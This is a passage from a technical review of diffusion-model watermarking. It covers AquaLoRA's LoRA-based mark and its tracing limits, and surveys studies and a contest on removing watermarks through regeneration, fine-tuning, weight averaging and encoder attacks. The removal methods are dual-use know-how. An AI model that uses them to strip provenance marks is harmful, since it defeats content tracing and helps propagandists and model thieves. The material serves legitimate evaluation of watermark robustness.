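L = L_BCE + λ L_LPIPS + μ L_PRVL

with λ = 5 and μ = 0.5. L_BCE is the usual penalty for wrong bits. The detector, a standard recognition network, reads the bits after the program has edited the picture with JPEG compression, cropping, blurring, noise or colour changes. L_LPIPS compares the marked picture with what the VAE returns when nothing is added to the latent. A comparison with the original picture would also penalise the damage that the VAE does on its own, which the message encoder can't repair.

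The last term, the peak regional variation loss, deals with blotches. Raising the weight on LPIPS made strong spots fainter, but it also weakened the pattern in places where nobody would have seen it. The new term looks only at the worst area of the picture:

V(x, y) = (1/3) Σ_c |I_o,c(x, y) − I_w,c(x, y)|

L_PRVL = max over x, y of (V ∗ K)(x, y)

V is the change at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. K is a small window of equal weights, so V ∗ K adds up the change around each point, and the loss, L_PRVL, is the largest of these sums. If one pattern spreads a change thinly over the whole picture and another concentrates the same total in one corner, the average change is the same, but L_PRVL is much higher for the concentrated pattern.

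The term made little difference by the usual measures. PSNR was 29.48 decibels without it, 29.59 with a squared-error term instead, and 29.85 with it. The benefit is clearer in the paper's example pictures, where both alternatives left visible local flaws, which PSNR can miss.

As with StegaStamp, training worked only in stages. The first stage fed δ alone to the VAE decoder and penalised only wrong bits. Once the message loss had fallen below 0.1, training added real pictures and the two quality terms. Without the first stage, the loss hardly fell.

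### The message as a set of strengths

The second stage puts the pattern into the U-Net with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to retrain a large model that takes less computation. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a change to it, expressed as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = A B. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank r of 10 gives A 10 columns and B 10 rows, so together they hold 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

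AquaLoRA places a third matrix between them, and this matrix carries the message:

ΔW = A S B

S = diag(1 + (1/√l) Σ_i f_i(b_i))

Here l is the number of bits, and f_i(b_i) is a learned vector I_i with r entries if bit b_i is 1, or a vector of r zeros if it is 0. The program adds these vectors, divides the sum by √l, adds 1 to every entry and puts the results along the diagonal of S, with zeros elsewhere. The sum of many unrelated vectors grows roughly with √l, so the division keeps S in a similar range for short and long messages.

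A small case shows the effect. Take four bits and a rank of 4, and let I_i be a vector with a 2 in place i and zeros elsewhere. For the message 1010, the sum is (2, 0, 2, 0). Dividing by √4 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and adding 1 gives

S = diag(2, 1, 2, 1)

Writing a_j for the columns of A and b_j for the rows of B, the change to the weights is then

ΔW = 2 a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + 2 a_3 b_3 + a_4 b_4

A LoRA is a sum of r simple changes, and the message sets the strength of each one. The message 0000 makes S the identity matrix, which leaves an ordinary LoRA that still alters the model. In the real system, r is 320 and each I_i can affect all 320 strengths.

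Feng and colleagues start training with vectors I_i that are perpendicular to one another, to keep the bits distinct. This gave a bit accuracy of 95.79%, compared with 95.02% for ordinary random vectors. The rank mattered more: bit accuracy was 92.23% at a rank of 128 and 96.29% at 512. A rank of 320 is high for a LoRA, but this costs the user nothing, because the program merges the change into the model before release:

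W_marked = W + α ΔW

The merged matrix has the same size as W, so merging doesn't make the model larger or slower. The strength α, which AquaLoRA sets to 1.05, trades picture fidelity against bit accuracy.

Unlike a WaDiff model, the merged model has no message input for a thief to change. But the maker must keep A, B and the vectors I_i private, because someone who had them and knew the message could calculate ΔW and subtract it.

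### Adding the pattern and nothing else

The U-Net has to learn to add δ to its pictures without changing in any other way. An obvious method is to collect captioned pictures, add δ to their latents and train as usual:

L_ordinary = E ‖ε_θ(sqrt(ābar_t)(x_0 + δ) + sqrt(1 − ābar_t) ε, t, c) − ε‖²

Here x_0 is the latent of a training picture, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the noise prediction of the U-Net being trained. Training this way also pulls the model towards the look of the collected pictures. For example, an anime model trained on holiday photographs would begin to lose its style.

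Feng and colleagues therefore set a different goal. The marked model should produce the same range of latents as the original model, each moved by δ. They call their method prior-preserving fine-tuning, and it replaces the true noise ε with the original model's prediction for the unmarked latent:

L_PPFT = E ‖ε_θ(sqrt(ābar_t)(x_0 + δ) + sqrt(1 − ābar_t) ε, t, c) − ε_orig(sqrt(ābar_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − ābar_t) ε, t, c)‖²

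To see why this is the right target, consider what moving every latent by δ does to the noisy mixtures. A mixture contains sqrt(ābar_t) times the latent, so x_t becomes

x'_t = x_t + sqrt(ābar_t) δ

The noise in the mixture is the same as before. The best noise prediction for x'_t in the shifted collection is therefore the best prediction for x_t in the original one. Suppose the marked model has learned this perfectly and returns the old prediction ε̂ for x'_t. Its estimate of the finished latent is

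(x'_t − sqrt(1 − ābar_t) ε̂) / sqrt(ābar_t) = x̂_0 + δ

This is the original model's estimate plus the pattern. The next DDIM mixture is the original model's mixture plus sqrt(ābar_(t−1)) δ, and the same relationship holds at every step down to the finished latent.

The published proof takes a longer route. It starts from the bound on likelihood that underlies diffusion training and compares the average result of each denoising step in the two models. One line is wrong. It gives the shifted process the same average as the original, μ_orig(x_t), but the correct value is

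μ_orig(x_t) + sqrt(ābar_(t−1)) δ

Restoring the missing term cancels the parts that contain δ and leaves only the difference between the two noise predictions, so the final loss is correct.

The proof applies only to a perfectly trained model. It doesn't show that a low-rank change to the weights can closely approximate such a model for all 2^48 messages, that people won't see δ, or that the mark will resist removal. Generation also starts from ordinary noise, but with Stable Diffusion's usual settings, the shifted process should start from noise that contains about 7% of δ. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore act as if it had started from slightly different noise.

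To train the LoRA, Feng and colleagues generated pictures from 10,000 captions of ordinary photographs and 10,000 prompts like those Stable Diffusion users write. At each step the program draws a random message, computes the matching S and δ, and adjusts A, B and the vectors I_i. This training doesn't need the detector, which WaDiff has to run at every marked step.

After 30 passes through the data, ordinary training gave a bit accuracy of 48.11%, no better than guessing, while prior-preserving fine-tuning gave 95.79%. Prior-preserving fine-tuning also changed the pictures less, with a DreamSim distance from the unmarked ones of 0.201, compared with 0.330 for ordinary training. The loss in ordinary training was about a hundred times larger, and AquaLoRA suggests that the model was mostly learning to imitate the training pictures. Bit accuracy under ordinary training was slowly improving,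 so the model might eventually have learned the message, but its style would have deteriorated further.

The two stages took 40 and 15 hours on one GPU. After that, writing a new message requires only matrix multiplication.

### Twenty-five community models

The LoRA is meant to be trained once on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then added to models that other people have customised. Feng and colleagues tested this on 25 models from Civitai, generating 100 pictures with each. These included models for anime, photorealistic and three-dimensional cartoon styles, and models of particular people and animals.

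Average bit accuracy was 93.61%. The researchers then trained the LoRA a little further for each of eight broad types, such as anime or celebrity, and used the version closest to each model's type. This raised the average to 94.81% and lowered the DreamSim distance from 0.219 to 0.204. The detector found 97.6% of the unedited pictures and 86.1% of the edited ones, at a threshold that should give one false alarm in a million. A creator therefore doesn't need a new watermark for every model, although an unusual style may need some extra training.

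AquaLoRA reports results for the individual edits on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the table, "found" is the true positive rate at the same threshold. The two regeneration tests work like the one for WaDiff.

| Edit | AquaLoRA, bit accuracy | AquaLoRA, found | Stable Signature, found | Tree-Ring, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour change | 93.38% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Crop to 80%, resize | 91.44% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 14.0% |
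| Blur | 95.85% | 99.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| Random noise | 93.00% | 95.8% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 94.92% | 99.8% | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Regeneration, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.58% | 78.0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Regeneration, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 86.83% | 75.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Average | 91.86% | 90.6% | 58.0% | 81.0% |

AquaLoRA has the best average mainly because it did not fail completely on any of the seven edits. Stable Signature did better on colour changes and cropping, and Tree-Ring did better on regeneration. The choice of edits also helped AquaLoRA, since two of the seven are forms of regeneration, which suits a mark in the latent. Feng and colleagues explain that generative models discard pixel-level detail when they redraw a picture, whereas their pattern is prominent in the latent. Both regeneration tests were mild, however, adding 10% and 20% of the full noise schedule.

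An outside test gave lower rates. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AuthenLoRA*, combined AquaLoRA with LoRAs for four styles or subjects and ran the same two kinds of regeneration. On average, the detector found 68.6% of the pictures after regeneration with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48.5% with version 2.1. The rates varied widely by style and subject. After regeneration with version 2.1, the detector found 81% of the pictures of a clothing design, 33% of those of an anime character and 1% of the pixel art.

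Feng and colleagues say the watermark is vulnerable to strong cropping and rotation. They trained the detector on crops down to half the width and height but not on rotations, and the only crop in their test was gentle. They attribute the weakness to the first stage, so a better latent watermark could replace that stage without changing how the U-Net is trained.

### What a user can change without retraining

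Someone who holds the weights can also change how the model runs. Bit accuracy stayed between 95.63% and 95.79% across six sampling procedures. It was 95.64% with 15 denoising steps and 94.98% with 100. A guidance scale of 10 lowered it to 94.55%, consistent with WaDiff, where strong guidance also weakened the mark. With three other VAE decoders, it stayed at 95.3% or higher, because the latent already contains the mark before decoding.

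Users of shared models often attach extra modules. Feng and colleagues added a style LoRA to marked character models and a character LoRA to marked style models, and measured bit accuracies of 92.64% and 93.91%. With ControlNet, an extra network that makes a picture follow a given outline, pose or depth map, bit accuracy was between 93.21% and 95.87%. A LoRA that speeds up generation to as few as four steps raised it to 97.04%. The researchers suspect that the fast pictures are smoother and less detailed, which makes the pattern easier to read.

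When a user asks Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a picture larger than the 512 by 512 pixels used in training, the mark is harder to detect because its pattern no longer lines up with the one the detector was trained to find. The researchers noticed that the pattern stays almost the same near the four corners, so they trained a variant by cutting the pattern into quarters and placing these in the corners of enlarged latents. They then trained the detector further on pictures of various sizes.

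This variant had a bit accuracy of 92.79% at the normal size, three points below the standard version, and 86.04% at 768 by 768 pixels. The researchers call the results practical. But if errors are independent, only about 65% of pictures at the larger size would have the 41 matching bits that detection requires, even before any editing.

AquaLoRA reports that its mark also doesn't adequately handle editing, inpainting (where the model repaints part of a picture) or outpainting (where it extends a picture past its edges). In all three, some of the final picture may come from a source that never had the mark. Stable Signature has a similar weakness when the model repaints a small area.

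### From detection to tracing

A bit accuracy of 95.79% sounds almost perfect, and it is enough to confirm a message that the checker already suspects. The detector found 99.0% of unedited pictures with a threshold of 41 matches. Picking one user out of a million takes 47 matches out of 48, so the detector may misread at most one bit. If errors are independent, the probability of that is

0.9579^48 + 48 × 0.0421 × 0.9579^47 ≈ 0.127 + 0.268 ≈ 0.39

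Only about 40% of unedited pictures would therefore point to a user. Calculated separately for each of the seven edits, the share averages about 16%. At the community models' average of 94.81%, the share is 28% before any editing.

The errors are probably not independent. If they were, the detector would miss only about one unedited picture in 1,200 at the threshold of 41, but it missed one in 100. Some pictures must have many more errors than others, which would leave more of the rest nearly free of errors. The true share could therefore be somewhat above 40%, but tracing would still fail for a large part of the pictures.

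Longer messages would help, even though the detector reads them less accurately. Feng and colleagues trained versions with 64 and 100 bits at a rank of 512. They call 64 bits a success with little loss and 100 bits a moderate decline, which is true of bit accuracy. The table adds the number of matching bits needed to keep the false positive rate for a million users below one in a million, and the share of unedited pictures that would reach that number if errors are independent.

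| Message length | Bit accuracy | Matches required | Expected share traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 95.79% | 47 | 39% |
| 64 bits | 94.47% | 59 | 86% |
| 100 bits | 90.11% | 85 | 96% |

Although the 100-bit version has the lowest bit accuracy, it would be by far the best of the three for tracing, because it can tolerate 15 errors instead of one. The higher rank doesn't explain the gain, since a 48-bit message at the same rank would still reach only about 46%. The order of the three versions is the same at the accuracies measured after editing. But a longer message alters the pictures more, with a DreamSim distance of 0.229 for 64 bits and 0.238 for 100.

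Someone investigating a copied model can often request many pictures from the suspect service and take a majority vote on each bit. If errors are independent, a vote across three pictures would reach 47 matches about 97% of the time. This doesn't help with a single picture found online, and it helps less if the model gets the same bits wrong in every picture.

### How much the pictures change

Feng and colleagues compared 5,000 pictures with ordinary photographs and found an FID of 24.88 for AquaLoRA and 24.26 for the unmarked model. A difference this small means little, and two watermarks that a separate program added to finished pictures even scored better than the unmarked model, at 23.84 and 23.26.

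However, the DreamSim distance between marked and unmarked pictures from the same starting noise was 0.201, more than ten times Stable Signature's 0.018, though less than Tree-Ring's 0.301. Small differences early in denoising grow in later steps, so the marked model produces a related but different picture. WaDiff limits this by using a null message in the early, noisy steps. AquaLoRA can't do the same, because the merged weights act at every step.

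This may matter a great deal to a creator who has spent weeks adjusting a style, but someone who downloads a marked model never sees the unmarked pictures and may not care that a tree has moved.

Shi and colleagues report that AquaLoRA leaves visible artefacts, and in their own tests a training loss like AquaLoRA's failed to suppress patches of strong colour. They also cite a PSNR of 29.09 decibels for AquaLoRA, which they measured by adding the pattern to latents with the encoder from the first stage. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because Stable Signature scored 29.25 in the same test and their own scheme 29.69. But Stable Signature can put its changes in textured areas, while AquaLoRA adds the same pattern to the latent whether the picture shows grass or clear sky. The criticism is therefore plausible, although Shi and colleagues' scheme also uses a fixed pattern and they concede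 that its traces are relatively visible.

The watermark caused no measured loss of image quality, with an FID of 68.36 for AquaLoRA and 68.98 for unmarked pictures. Average bit accuracy was 93.59%, close to the original results. It was above 96% for three of the four subjects but 84.27% for pixel art, whose flat colours and hard edges differ most from the photographs used in the first stage.

The 100% false positive rate that Shi and colleagues report for AquaLoRA and Stable Signature looks worse than it is, because they counted a picture as unmarked only if the detector returned all zeros or all ones. Neither detector was trained to do that. Both return some string of bits for every picture, and a false alarm in the usual sense occurs only when the string from an unmarked picture comes close to a registered message.

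A later comparison found much more damage. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined AquaLoRA with LoRAs for particular subjects and for artistic styles, using 3,000 prompts for each.

| Measure | Subjects, unmarked | Subjects, AquaLoRA | Styles, unmarked | Styles, AquaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.53 | 20.22 | 18.12 | 31.42 |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP score) | 30.15 | 24.28 | 27.15 | 21.45 |
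| Bit accuracy | – | 86.38% | – | 86.76% |

The rise in FID for styles is too large to dismiss, and the lower CLIP score means the pictures also matched their descriptions less well. In the example pictures, AquaLoRA changed the shape of a wave drawn in the style of the Japanese artist Hokusai. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between the two LoRAs, which were trained separately and alter the same layers.

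Other parts of the comparison call for caution. It gives a DreamSim distance of 0.19 for a frequency watermark added to finished pictures, whereas Feng and colleagues measured 0.017 for the same watermark. A mark that faint can't rearrange a picture, so the two groups must have calculated the distance differently. The comparison's bit accuracy of about 86% also conflicts with the 92% to 94% that Feng and colleagues measured with added LoRAs, and with the results for three of the four subjects in *AuthenLoRA*, possibly because the comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas AquaLoRA was developed for version 1.5. All the outside measurements come from designers of rival schemes, who had reason to want a weak baseline. They also differ enough that a creator should test the mark on her own style before publishing.

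### Merging and retraining a marked model

Two people with differently marked copies can average their weights. Feng and colleagues tried this and recorded how often the detector read a 1.

| | Second message has 0 | Second message has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First message has 0 | 4% | 53% |
| First message has 1 | 47% | 97% |

As with Stable Signature, the detector nearly always reads the bits on which the two messages agree and reads the rest no better than chance. Each user's message would match roughly 35 of the 48 bits, too few even for detection, and AquaLoRA has no code to identify users who collude. Averaging is also a common way to blend two styles, so people may erase a message by accident.

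Subtracting one copy from the other might tell an attacker more. If the copies come from the same model, everything else cancels and only the marks remain:

W_1 − W_2 = α A (S_1 − S_2) B

The difference reveals which directions in the weights the watermark uses. An attacker might then damage the mark by altering the weights only in those directions. Feng and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

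AquaLoRA does consider an attacker who retrains the model to remove the mark, but assumes that he lacks the creator's private training pictures and has to use public ones. Retraining a marked cartoon model on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, gradually removed the watermark, but it also removed the cartoon style. The mark survived better in a LoRA with a rank of 512 than in one with a rank of 320. The paper concludes that an attacker can't remove the mark without losing what made the model worth stealing.

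That conclusion holds only for a thief who wants the creator's style. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SleeperMark*, considered one who adapts the marked model to a different style. They marked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AquaLoRA and trained a small LoRA on pictures in the style of the anime series Naruto. After fewer than 100 training steps, they could no longer extract the message.

This seems to conflict with the tests in which added LoRAs left the message readable, probably because those LoRAs came from elsewhere and their training had never acted against the mark. When someone trains a marked model directly on unmarked pictures, every picture lacks the same pattern, so every step pushes the model to stop producing it. Because δ is uniform, the U-Net learned it easily and can probably unlearn it easily too. Someone who trains the model on a new style can therefore remove the mark without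 knowing it was there.

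## Removal by redrawing, 2023 to 2026

Most people who want to remove a watermark have only the marked picture. They can pass it through a second generative model, which redraws the scene and tends to leave the mark out. This attack, known as regeneration, requires no access to the model that made the picture or to the watermark detector.

### What the noise hides and what the model restores

Regeneration usually has two steps. The attacker first adds random noise to the picture or its latent, which makes the marked and unmarked versions harder to tell apart. A model trained to remove noise then reconstructs a clean picture by filling in whatever is most plausible given what remains visible. The model restores a face or a tree easily because its training pictures contained many of them, but it removes most of the hidden pattern along with the noise because the pattern was not in those pictures.

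Compressing the picture into a latent also weakens the mark. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a simplified encoder that keeps only the d directions, out of n, in which natural pictures vary. A natural picture passes through unchanged, while a mark that resembles random noise keeps only d/n of its squared size. A Stable Diffusion picture has 16,384 latent numbers and 786,432 pixel values, so d/n is 1/48 and the mark would shrink to about a seventh of its size. Real encoders don't fit this simplified model exactly, and AquaLoRA avoids much of the loss by putting its pattern directly in the latent.

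The attacker has to choose how much noise to add, because much of the mark survives without any noise, while pure noise destroys the picture along with the mark. Cao and colleagues describe a later variant that starts from fresh noise containing no trace of the mark, so the model needs another source of information about what the picture shows.

### A proof for faint marks

Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration defeats every possible detector if the mark is faint enough relative to the noise. The proof makes three assumptions. The marked picture x_w lies within a distance Δ of the unmarked picture x:

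‖x_w − x‖ ≤ Δ

The encoder φ stretches the difference between the two by at most a factor L:

‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x_w − x‖

And the attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the encoded picture. Any detector with a false positive rate F then misses marked pictures at a rate of at least

Φ(Φ^(−1)(1 − F) − LΔ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

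To see where this comes from, imagine a detector that already has both x and x_w and only has to decide which of them the noisy version came from. That is the same as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. The redrawing can't make the task easier, because the model works only from the noisy version. The formula gives these upper limits on the share of marked pictures that any detector can find:

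| Separation LΔ/σ | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.009% |
| 3 | 75% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 60% |

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks, because Δ adds up the change over the whole picture while σ is the noise in a single number. A mark with a PSNR of 40 decibels in a 512 by 512 picture has a Δ of about 8.9, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the attacker added noise directly to the pixels, a separation of 1 would require a standard deviation of 8.9, which would destroy the picture. The proof therefore guarantees removal at tolerable noise levels only if the encoder shrinks the mark greatly. Zhao and colleagues can measure the shrinkage for a given picture but know of no useful general limit for neural encoders. They add that a designer could shape a mark so that the encoder enlarges it.

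Real detectors are much weaker than the theorem's imaginary detector because they have no copy of the original image to compare with. When Zhao and colleagues attacked a frequency watermark, its detector performed below the theorem's upper limit. The theorem explains why faint marks are fragile, but the evidence that ordinary regeneration removes them comes mainly from experiments.

A second theorem concerns quality. Suppose the model restores the unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, and fails to do so with probability δ. It then restores the marked picture to within the same distance, with a probability of failure of at most

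e^((LΔ/σ)²) √δ

With a separation of 1 and a δ of one in 10,000, the bound is 2.7%. With a separation of 3, it is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover how well the model restores pictures, which depends on the model and the amount of noise.

Zhao and colleagues tested regeneration on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures, using four watermarks added after the image is made. At a false positive rate of 1%, regeneration removed over 99% of the marks made by a frequency watermark, RivaGAN and SSL, which hides its message in the features of a recognition network. It removed StegaStamp's marks only with heavy noise, which also did more damage to the picture. Before any attack, pictures marked by StegaStamp had a PSNR of 28.5 decibels, compared with 39.4 to 41.8 for the others, so StegaStamp changes a picture about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much. Its mark was the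 most visible of the four and the hardest to remove, as the theorem would suggest.

The theorem applies to any marked picture that has a nearly identical unmarked version, including pictures marked during generation. It covers Stable Signature, for example, because the original decoder turns the same latent into almost the same picture without the mark. But Tree-Ring changes the layout, so Δ is very large and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Attackers also want to keep the layout, which helps preserve the mark. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted their attack and recommended more work on such "semantic" watermarks.

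### A walk among equally good pictures

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, made a broader argument that also covers marks tied to a picture's content. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly reducing quality, and weak if it has to survive only a specified set of changes. They argue that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools, which they call oracles.

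The quality oracle scores how well a picture y matches a description x, from 0 to 1. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a picture, such as repainting a patch. Each change has at least a fixed probability ε of not lowering the quality. The attacker makes such changes repeatedly, keeping only those that do not lower the score. This produces a random walk through the set of good pictures.

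If the false positive rate is low, any given picture is very unlikely to count as marked under a randomly drawn key. If the walk can reach every good picture from every other one and does not get caught in a fixed cycle, its position eventually stops depending on where it started. The final picture is then unrelated to the key, and the detector flags it with a probability of at most F, the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − F)/2, using a number of changes proportional to t/ε, where t is the number of steps the walk needs to become independent of its starting point. The probability is halved because the basic theorem assumes only that the walk works among pictures of at least median quality. A stronger assumption brings it close to 1 − F.

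The argument holds however strong the mark is and wherever in the generator it is placed, and the attacker does not need to know which scheme the provider uses. It therefore applies to Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code as well. However, the final picture only has to be as good a response to the description as the original, so it may show something quite different. The attack is therefore useful to a propagandist who needs any convincing picture of a flooded street, but not to a thief who wants one particular illustration.

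The theorem also puts no limit on t, which could be too large for any real attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test on pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion XL, one marked with Stable Signature and the other with a frequency watermark. They measured the average probability that an unmarked picture would, by chance, match the message as well as the tested picture did. The attack raised this probability from 6 in a million to 5.9% for Stable Signature, and from 18 in a million to 20.6% for the frequency watermark. GPT-4 scored the pictures before and after the attack against each other on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average scores of −0.09 and −0.14 slightly favored the originals. The researchers call these results preliminary because the model that repainted the patches was not much weaker than the ones that made the pictures. Both marks were also faint enough to be vulnerable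 to ordinary regeneration, so the test gives little support to the wider claim.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the two assumptions on watermarked text. After hundreds of changes, language models could still tell which of two original texts each altered one came from, so the result of the walk still depended on where it began. The best automatic judge of quality was only 77% accurate when compared with human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% once people had rejected the texts that had become worse.

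These results weaken the general argument, but they are less reassuring for pictures, because an attack can erase a mark long before the walk reaches a point where its result no longer depends on where it started. Regeneration erases the mark this way, and anyone can still see which original the redrawn picture came from.

### WAVES: three marks and 26 attacks

In *WAVES*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) built the first large benchmark to measure watermark removal and image quality together. They tested three watermarks that represent different places to put the mark: Stable Signature in the decoder, Tree-Ring in the starting noise and StegaStamp in the finished picture. They ran 26 attacks at several strengths on pictures from three collections and measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also combined eight quality measures into a single damage score, on which the least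 damaged tenth of all attacked pictures score up to 0.1 and the most damaged tenth score 0.9 or more.

The table gives averages over all strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Damage | Stable Signature found | Tree-Ring found | StegaStamp found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing by a diffusion model | 0.30–0.33 | 0.1% | 61.2% | 94.3% |
| Four redrawings in a row | 0.44–0.48 | 0.0% | 44.3% | 90.9% |
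| Passing through a VAE like the generator's | 0.21–0.24 | 21.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 0.26–0.28 | 79.3% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Rotation | 0.62–0.65 | 59.4% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| Blur | 1.20–1.22 | 0.0% | 56.3% | 41.4% |

A single redrawing did only slightly more damage than JPEG compression but removed almost every Stable Signature mark, because the attacker's model has its own, unmarked decoder. Even a VAE without a diffusion model removed most of these marks.

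Unlike Zhao and colleagues, An and colleagues found that redrawing a Tree-Ring picture once greatly reduced detection while keeping the picture in reasonable shape. The amount of noise probably explains much of the disagreement, since the detector found every Tree-Ring picture after the mild regeneration in *AquaLoRA*. Redrawing also weakens marks tied to a picture's layout, though more slowly than it weakens faint patterns.

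Tree-Ring had another weakness. Its detector depends on the VAE encoder, so an attacker who has the same encoder can make small changes to the pixels that greatly alter the latent. This attack reduced average detection to 44.8% with a damage score of only 0.25, and to almost zero at the highest strength, but Stable Signature and StegaStamp pictures remained detectable more than 99% of the time. An and colleagues therefore advise companies not to build a watermarked generator around a public VAE.

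StegaStamp was the most robust of the three overall. That result applies to attackers who know nothing about the scheme, as nearly all the attacks in the benchmark assumed.

### The 2024 removal contest

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, *Erasing the Invisible*, showed how much that assumption matters. Entrants received 300 marked pictures in each of two tracks. They knew nothing about the marks in one track, but in the other they knew the methods, a variant of StegaStamp on half the pictures and a variant of Tree-Ring on the rest. The organisers scored each entry on the share of marks still detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% and on a combined measure of quality loss.

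Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, report the leading results.

| Track and rank | Marks still detected | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|
| Methods unknown, first | 4.3% | 0.136 |
| Methods unknown, second | 6.3% | 0.158 |
| Methods unknown, third | 8.7% | 0.177 |
| Methods known, first | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| Methods known, second | 5.0% | 0.176 |
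| Methods known, third | 12.7% | 0.222 |

Several teams removed about 90% or more of the marks, even without knowing the watermarking methods. StegaStamp, which had done well in WAVES, gave little protection. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry that ranked fifth among 65 participants and removed the mark from all 150 test images with a quality loss of 0.130. StegaStamp's encoder is public, so entrants could make and study as many marked images as they liked.

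The winners also had to trade removal against quality. In the track with known methods, an early version of their entry left only 2.3% of marks detectable, but its quality loss was 0.192. Repairing the pictures cut the loss to 0.153 but raised the share of detectable marks to 3.7%. For StegaStamp, the final pictures had a PSNR of 28.1 decibels and an SSIM of 0.82, so the changes were measurable, though the winners consider them hard to see.

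The contest was somewhat easier than a real attack, because entrants could submit up to five times a day and see their scores. An attacker with no access to the detector would not learn which attempts had worked.

### From deliberate attacks to everyday editing

As image models became editing tools, researchers began to test whether watermarks survive the edits ordinary users make. W-Bench, which Lu, Zhou and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested eleven watermarks that are added after the image is generated. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark covers ordinary distortions and four other kinds of change: regeneration, edits to the whole picture, edits to one part of it, and turning a still picture into a video. Of these four, only regeneration is mainly an attack, since someone who changes the season in a landscape or animates a portrait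 may have no interest in the watermark.

In WARP, a much larger study from September 2026, Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks, six of them added during generation, against 34 attacks. Regeneration with a recent image model was among the most destructive attacks and left very little of most marks added by a separate program. Gaussian Shading survived much better, as did MaXsive, which also puts its mark in the starting noise and includes an X-shaped template for correcting rotation and similar changes.

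High resolution protected watermarks less against regeneration than against other attacks. Many detectors shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out small disturbances. Attacks that smooth away disturbances caused an average bit error of 17.2% in a collection of 299 by 299 pixel pictures, but only 8.8% in a collection of 2,040 by 1,300 pixel pictures. The error from regeneration fell only from 37.1% to 30.6%, because the model had replaced the content itself.

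Redrawn pictures scored at or near the top of all the attacked pictures on quality measures that don't use the original for comparison, but their LPIPS distance from the original was high. A propagandist may therefore lose nothing by redrawing a picture, while someone who needs a faithful copy has to accept visible differences. Abud and colleagues found that some programs designed specifically to remove watermarks caused many bit errors while changing the picture less.

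Their conclusion that only marks added during generation reliably survive redrawing is too broad. Stable Signature also adds its marks during generation, but in WAVES a single redrawing removed nearly all of them. Marks placed in the starting noise survived better in these tests.

### Redrawing by commercial image models

Earlier attackers needed some skill and a model they could run themselves. In *One Prompt Is Enough* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues examined what happens when someone simply asks a commercial image model to reproduce a picture. They tested three older watermarks that are added to finished pictures: RivaGAN and two frequency schemes, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd. Using OpenAI's and Google's editing services, they gave each of six models 100 photographs marked with each watermark, which produced 1,800 pictures.

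The table converts their bit errors into bit accuracy. PSNR and SSIM compare the result with the marked photograph.

| Image model | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 50.6% | 50.9% | 54.3% | 14.0 | 0.41 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 56.5% | 50.4% | 53.5% | 15.1 | 0.41 |
| GPT Image 2 | 57.3% | 54.8% | 63.8% | 17.0 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | 58.9% | 58.3% | 84.3% | 20.5 | 0.57 |
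| Nano Banana Pro | 58.4% | 70.5% | 82.8% | 25.9 | 0.75 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 58.9% | 73.4% | 87.7% | 30.3 | 0.88 |

OpenAI's models erased most of each message but changed the pictures substantially. A PSNR of 17 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 36 brightness levels out of 255. The results still looked good. GPT Image 2 tended to brighten and sharpen dull photographs, and its pictures scored better on measures of naturalness than those from any ordinary distortion in the study. Google's models stayed closer to the source and kept more of the watermark.

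Newer models from both companies reproduced images more faithfully and, on average, preserved more of the watermark's message. This suggests that better generators will not always make removal easier. A model that reproduces fine detail more accurately may also reproduce part of a watermark.

A damaged message may still be detectable. With a 32-bit message, the length that Zhao and colleagues used for RivaGAN, an accuracy of 87.7% means about 28 correct bits. Only about one unmarked picture in 100,000 would match that many by chance, so a detector checking for a known message could still find many of the pictures from Nano Banana 2. DwtDct did badly with every model, but it is a weak mark. A conventional noise filter reduced its bit accuracy to 59.0%, as Nano Banana 2 did, and changed the pictures less.

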